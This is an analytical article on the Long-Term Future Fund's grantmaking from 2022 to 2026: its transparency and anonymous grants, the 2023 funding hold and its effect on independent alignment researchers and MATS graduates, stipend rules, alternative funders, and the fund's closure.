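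Bergal had stopped requiring the reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She hoped that individual managers would keep writing about their grants voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that few would do so without her encouragement. Bergal and colleagues published a new report on 2 August 2023 that covered sixteen months, with long explanations for some grants and brief entries for the rest. A donor who wanted to know how the managers had chosen grants in early 2022 therefore had to wait well over a year for a partial explanation.

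### Grants without a public record

Some grants were missing from the database too. In November 2021, Bergal and a colleague announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that applicants could ask for no public report. They said this request would very rarely affect funding decisions for individuals and new organisations. Bergal said several people had told the fund they weren't applying because of the reports. An applicant might worry about future employers or need money for mental health support.

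| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants recommended | $13.0M | $6.29M |
| No public report | 52 grantees, $1.41M | 13 grantees, $529,819 |
| Share of money with no report | 11% | 8% |
| Reported without a name | No separate total | 25 grantees, $790,251 |

Unreported grants fell from about three a month to about one. But in the second period the public could not see who had received 21% of the money, counting both unreported and anonymised grants. Devon Fritz, a donor, had suggested anonymised reports as a compromise in 2021. Fritz doubted that mental health grants were a good way to improve the long-term future and wanted at least to know how much the fund spent on them. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to refuse even anonymised reporting.

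Bergal saw the change as a trade-off between making more good grants and adding to public knowledge. She preferred more grants but accepted that others might reasonably disagree. A commenter called Larks replied that she had left out a third purpose, raising money. When Open Philanthropy makes an anonymous grant, the people providing the money can still find out about it. The Long-Term Future Fund's donors were members of the public, so they couldn't see grants that were hidden from the public. This objection became much stronger in August 2023, when the managers were asking those donors for millions of dollars.

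In April 2022 Parikh told a worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so donors' money would not pay for projects they couldn't see. The later payout report is hard to reconcile with this, since it counts the $1.41 million within the fund's own spending and mentions only two referrals to other funders. Parikh also said that EA Funds mainly suited donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement. Another commenter, Robert Jones, pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending the funds to "most people", who had no way to assess the managers.

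Linch came to share some of these doubts. The payout report to March 2024 described an anonymous $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology, and Linch wrote there that he had turned slightly against anonymous grants over the previous year. He had thought anonymity was meant to protect sensitive personal matters or, less often, dangerous information. He suspected that some grantees now asked for it just because having a public funder was annoying, which made sense for each of them but left everyone else less well informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

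### Writing for donors

Bergal expected payout reports to become more frequent as the fund raised more of its own money, and for a while the managers did write much more. Between August and November 2023 they published the fundraising appeal, the posts on marginal grants and adverse selection, and the question session. When readers on LessWrong asked for assurances that the fund would not pay for harmful work, several managers admitted they could not give strong ones.

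In the September question session, Linch thought the fund was doing reasonably well on transparency, "especially recently", though compared with a mediocre baseline. He thought it treated applicants badly because it was slow and rarely gave feedback. Parikh argued that the fund was more open than Longview or Open Philanthropy, but conceded that those two might not need to be as open because they raised less from the public. Some of the new openness took time away from applicants, since Linch was writing for donors when he could have been answering applications.

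The next payout report, covering the eleven months to March 2024, explained seven grants in detail and often described their results. In one entry, the fund praised independent interpretability research it had supported, but included a senior researcher's objection that similar work at Anthropic was much more valuable. The fund seems to have published no payout report for its last two years, though its managers did publish the December 2024 list of grants near the bar, and Parikh disclosed in August 2026 that about $3.7 million remained as the fund closed. The fund thus wrote most about its decisions when it most needed donations. For the successor fund, EA Funds promised quick, reliable replies and a quarterly report on what it funds and why.

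## What happened to independent alignment researchers

### Applications on hold

In the summer of 2023, the managers put on hold roughly the lowest 40% of grants above the bar, according to the payout report that Bergal and colleagues published on 2 August. They called the hold temporary while they waited to see how much money would arrive, and Bergal expected to make several of the grants later. Until then, these applicants were waiting for a decision.

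Some applicants didn't know why they were still waiting. One reader of the report had just spoken to an applicant who had never heard of the hold and suspected that it applied to them. A fund manager replied that they planned to write to the affected applicants that week, unless donations suddenly rose. Around the end of August, another applicant commented that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice and heard nothing. The fund apologised for missing the emails and said an explanation should now have reached them.

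That comment seems to be the only public first-hand account from an individual waiting for a grant that summer. It does not make clear whether the application was on hold or just late.

Alignment researchers were better protected than the fund's other applicants. According to Zhang and colleagues' question session, the managers had decided by September to reserve nearly all their scarce money for alignment, and no manager objected. The next payout report lists 25 grants dated July to September, none of them for biosecurity, the fund's other main priority.

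### MATS graduates and their stipends

A delay of a few months did the most harm to people whose income was about to stop, many of whom had just finished SERI MATS (later MATS). Because the programme lasted a fixed time, graduates who wanted to finish the research they had begun there needed new income almost at once. The extension grants in the fund's records mostly ran for three to six months, so a four-month wait could be as long as the grant itself.

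Some of these graduates were also close to the funding bar, where the hold applied. In the payout report to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the managers gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford after comparing him with "marginal MATS graduates". This is compatible with Habryka's higher opinion of that summer's MATS applications, since a good batch can still contain many borderline cases.

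The fund set stipends in a way that left researchers with little protection against a gap in funding. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the same place and took about 70% of that. The manager usually accepted a request close to this figure. Otherwise, the manager considered changing the request, and was more likely to lower a high one than to raise a low one. Parikh, who described this procedure in the earlier payout report, noted that grantees received no health insurance, office or administrative support, and had less financial security than most employees.

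Habryka thought self-employed people should receive 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs, but the written procedure doesn't mention this increase. If the managers left it out, a $70,000 stipend for someone who could earn $100,000 in industry was worth about as much as a salary of $50,000–58,000.

A reader asked why the managers didn't use academic pay as their benchmark, which would have been cheaper. One reply was that professors accept lower pay partly for prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't offer. Parikh also pointed out that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. But the 70% rule was mainly for newcomers, and established researchers could receive far more than a typical stipend. For example, the fund gave John Wentworth $200,000 for a year in January 2024.

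### Fewer grants of the same size

The two payout reports that cover the shortage show that the number of grants fell sharply while their average size barely changed.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
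| Share accepted after a full evaluation | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The managers had considered paying people less, but the averages suggest that they mostly dealt with the shortage by supporting fewer people. An increase in hopeless applications did not cause the fall in the acceptance rate. Managers rejected a smaller share without a full evaluation in the second period (about 19%, compared with 25% in the first), yet they accepted the remaining applications at less than half the earlier rate.

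The fall in the acceptance rate may be smaller than it looks. The Long-Term Future Fund's own count for March 2022 to March 2023 gives a rate of 30% rather than 37.4%. The two counts cover slightly different periods and probably treat undecided applications differently. If the managers had accepted 30% of the 825 applications in the second period, about 90 more people or projects would have received an offer. At 37.4%, about 150 more would have.

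Neither figure shows how many good alignment researchers went without funding, because the applications covered every field the fund supported and some rejected applicants probably found money or jobs elsewhere. The applicant pool had also changed, and the managers thought it had improved. That should have raised the acceptance rate if the bar for funding had stayed the same, but the bar had risen. It had already risen once during the first period, so the earlier rate combines a generous year with a few stricter months.

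In the second period, the managers accepted 159 applications but had paid only 141 grants by the time of the report. Some of the other 18 grants may have been waiting for paperwork, and some applicants may have taken jobs instead.

### The October rise

By mid-September, Linch (2023) no longer considered the fund very short of money. If the fund released many applications it had been holding when donations arrived, grants should have risen soon after that. The second payout report gives an award month for 122 grants.

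| Award month | Grants | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 7 | $221,000 |
| June | 16 | $238,000 |
| July | 9 | $390,000 |
| August | 8 | $400,000 |
| September | 8 | $165,000 |
| October | 19 | $514,000 |
| November | 7 | $208,000 |
| December | 7 | $268,000 |
| January 2024 | 7 | $421,000 |
| February | 7 | $184,000 |
| March | 16 | $1,119,000 |
| April | 11 | $502,000 |

Some of the 19 grants in October had probably been on hold, but the report doesn't identify any. The number of grants more than doubled that month and then fell straight back, as it would if the managers had cleared a backlog. But June and March each had 16 grants without any known release of held applications, so October wasn't exceptional. Two of the October grants, $14,880 each to Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, paid for a study they had already done. Award dates can also lag behind decisions, since the report ends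 in March 2024 but lists 11 awards from April.

Surprisingly, the fund made fewer grants per month in the four months after October than it had in the summer, when it was desperately short of money. It awarded only about $270,000 a month, roughly half of what Linch had said in September it could afford. Grants without a date would add perhaps $75,000 a month. Very large awards in March then raised the average for October to March to about $450,000 a month. Still, applicants didn't get quick relief when the cash shortage ended, which fits the critics' view that the fund also had too few people to make decisions.

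MATS graduates seem to have followed the same pattern. At least 16 of the dated grants, worth about $477,000, supported research connected with the programme. Only four came between August and December 2023, although Habryka had said in August that many participants were applying. Seven came in March and April 2024, as members of a later cohort sought extensions. The grant descriptions are brief and may not always mention MATS, and other funders may have supported some of the 2023 graduates.

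### Researchers in the public record

Alex Turner had received several grants from the fund since 2019. In 2023 the managers approved another $220,000 for a year of research on how training shapes the goals and internal workings of AI systems. Habryka, who evaluated the application, disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but thought Turner had found more of interest in it than expected. He ranked the grants to Turner among the fund's best of recent years.

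The fund had not paid the $220,000 when Bergal and colleagues published their report, and the next report doesn't list the payment. Turner may have found a job or another funder, or the fund may have made the payment without reporting it. Habryka didn't say that the grant was on hold, so it can't be counted as a grant lost to the shortage. The fund continued to support related research, paying $40,000 to turn work on steering language models through their internal activations into academic papers, and $30,000 towards the running costs of a group called Team Shard.

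Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham kept their funding, and both received grants in October 2023. Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. They worked on sparse autoencoders, which help researchers see what a language model is representing. Each neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

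Anthropic later published similar work, and Linch counted the research by both groups among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, arguing that the two results appeared at about the same time but only Anthropic's contained enough evidence to persuade others to build on it. Linch found this plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge. He told a reader that the critic did not work at Anthropic.

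If the critic is right, the fund could have rejected Smith and Cunningham with little loss to the field's research, because Anthropic was about to produce a better version of their work. But Linch believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. If so, the stipends were useful as training, even if the papers added little.

Gaps between grants are harder to identify. Sviatoslav Chalnev received six months' support for independent interpretability research in July 2023 and again in April 2024. If the first stipend began when the fund awarded it, it ran out about three months before the second award. Chalnev may have had savings or other work, and the record doesn't include the date of either application. The fund's records also omit rejected applicants, so any set of cases drawn from them makes the shortage look milder than it was.

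### Other funders

Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative, but one of its grantmakers, who knew the fund's applications, estimated in the September question session that only about 10% of the higher-rated applicants had also applied there. Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research at the time, and only one person working full-time on such grants. It still supported researchers it found in other ways, and the grantmaker thought it might fund some MATS participants.

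Most of the other 90% had never applied to Open Philanthropy, so the low overlap doesn't show that it had rejected them. Many had no suitable programme to apply to. Habryka expected that if they all applied, most would wait for months or receive a quick reply sending them back to funders like the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, but this helped less than outsiders might expect, because Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating whatever the fund couldn't afford. The fund's managers were working on a system that would let Open Philanthropy look at some of their applications without any obligation.

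Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka ran, was a more realistic substitute in 2023. It recommended $9.62 million in grants that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly twice what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in the eleven months to March 2024. Linch said that the two shared some applicants and evaluators, so Lightspeed probably supported some of the researchers the fund couldn't pay. But he had also heard that Lightspeed was overloaded, and Wentworth had reported that it was short of money too.

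Manifund could move faster because it gave individual experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend as they chose, but its grants depended on a regrantor noticing a project. In 2025 Apart Research, a training organisation that had received $272,800 from the Long-Term Future Fund the year before, raised $135,000 through Manifund. Manifund lists $100,000 of that as coming from one regrantor, Richard Ngo.

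The fund's managers tried to pass held applications to other grantmakers, but the payout report for the eleven months to March 2024 counts only "at least 2" referrals. Most applicants who needed another funder probably had to find one themselves.

### Grants or jobs

A smaller supply of stipends would matter less if most applicants were better off in jobs. When a reader asked in 2024 why the fund made so few grants for AI policy, one fund manager replied that they often thought applicants were better suited to joining an existing organisation than to working alone or starting something new. The manager was glad that policy organisations could take on many junior people, but said that only a handful of organisations were active in technical safety, so this advice was much less useful to alignment researchers.

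Employment has advantages for a beginner. A manager in the September 2023 question session preferred junior policy applicants to have good mentors, because this made them less likely to become directionless or depressed. The managers similarly thought Mukobi's degree offered more social support and carried less personal risk than independent research. Mukobi published several papers, was accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and graduated early, leaving part of the grant unspent.

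Stipends were often a way into a job. Another manager said that for many junior grantees, the main benefit was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. Seen this way, a six-month stipend is a fairly cheap trial, and the policy can be worthwhile even if most trials fail. The policy's value depends on how many grantees go on to do useful work, a figure the fund never published.

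Other grantees were pursuing ideas that few employers would have paid for. Wentworth's $200,000 supported a theory of how different minds might come to divide the world into the same concepts. The case for employment is weakest for researchers like him, who already have a record and their own research programme. They were also the most likely to keep their grants, so the shortage probably did the most harm to newcomers, who had more to gain from a job but often couldn't get one.

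Jobs remained scarce for juniors. In late 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations were extremely selective because they lacked senior researchers to supervise new staff. AI tools were making this worse by raising the standard human researchers had to meet.

### From 2024 to 2026

By the spring of 2024 the fund's cash crisis was over. The fund was preparing to leave Effective Ventures, and it later became part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its ambitions seem to have shrunk from the $1 million a month that its managers had wanted in 2023. In the fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps*, a manager later argued that the fund needed "likely well over $1M annually" because other funders accepted applications only at certain times, wanted long track records or avoided controversial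 work.

When the fund closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023. Parikh's reasons for closing it were that other funders now made many small grants in technical safety and career changes, and that he and his colleagues had other valuable things to do. In the closing announcement from EA Funds, he also said that some of the grants he found most exciting, including ones to individuals, had created legal difficulties for CEA, and that he had gradually begun to limit what he would consider as a result.

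About $2.8 million of the balance was for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Individuals could apply there, and the fund passed on pending applications where it had permission. In his announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million and promised recommendations by 22 October, with further rounds every three months. Funders could also give trusted people budgets for immediate grants, which the next round might repay. If this works as planned, a researcher whose stipend is about to end will not have to wait for a round to finish.

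The remaining $0.9 million, approximately, went to the Transformative AI Fund. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and it accepts applications from individuals at any time, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. But in the launch announcement, EA Funds argued that the field already had many ways to find and train people and now lacked organisations to employ them. Given those priorities, the fund may suit a researcher who wants to start an organisation better than one who wants another six months of independent work.

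Other programmes have opened, but they are not easy for unknown independent researchers to enter. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy for academics and independent researchers. It considers only people nominated by established experts because it has too few evaluators for an open call, according to its *Grantmaking* page. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of its £27 million Alignment Project and chose 60. The applications came from 466 institutions, which suggests that most applicants already had an academic or professional base.

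Meanwhile, many more people are entering the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 survey of the field's hiring needs, projected that 2,000–2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. If just one in ten wanted a stipend to continue their research independently, they would need 200–250 grants, more than the Long-Term Future Fund funded in the eleven months to March 2024.

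The survey's author thought the field had plenty of junior researchers but too few senior researchers to supervise them and too few grantmakers to assess them. The author relied on an estimate of only 30–60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, and thought that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably supplied well over half of the philanthropic money. The author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material published by MATS and Coefficient Giving staff. MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni had gone on to work in AI safety, but the author doubted that less prestigious programmes did as well.
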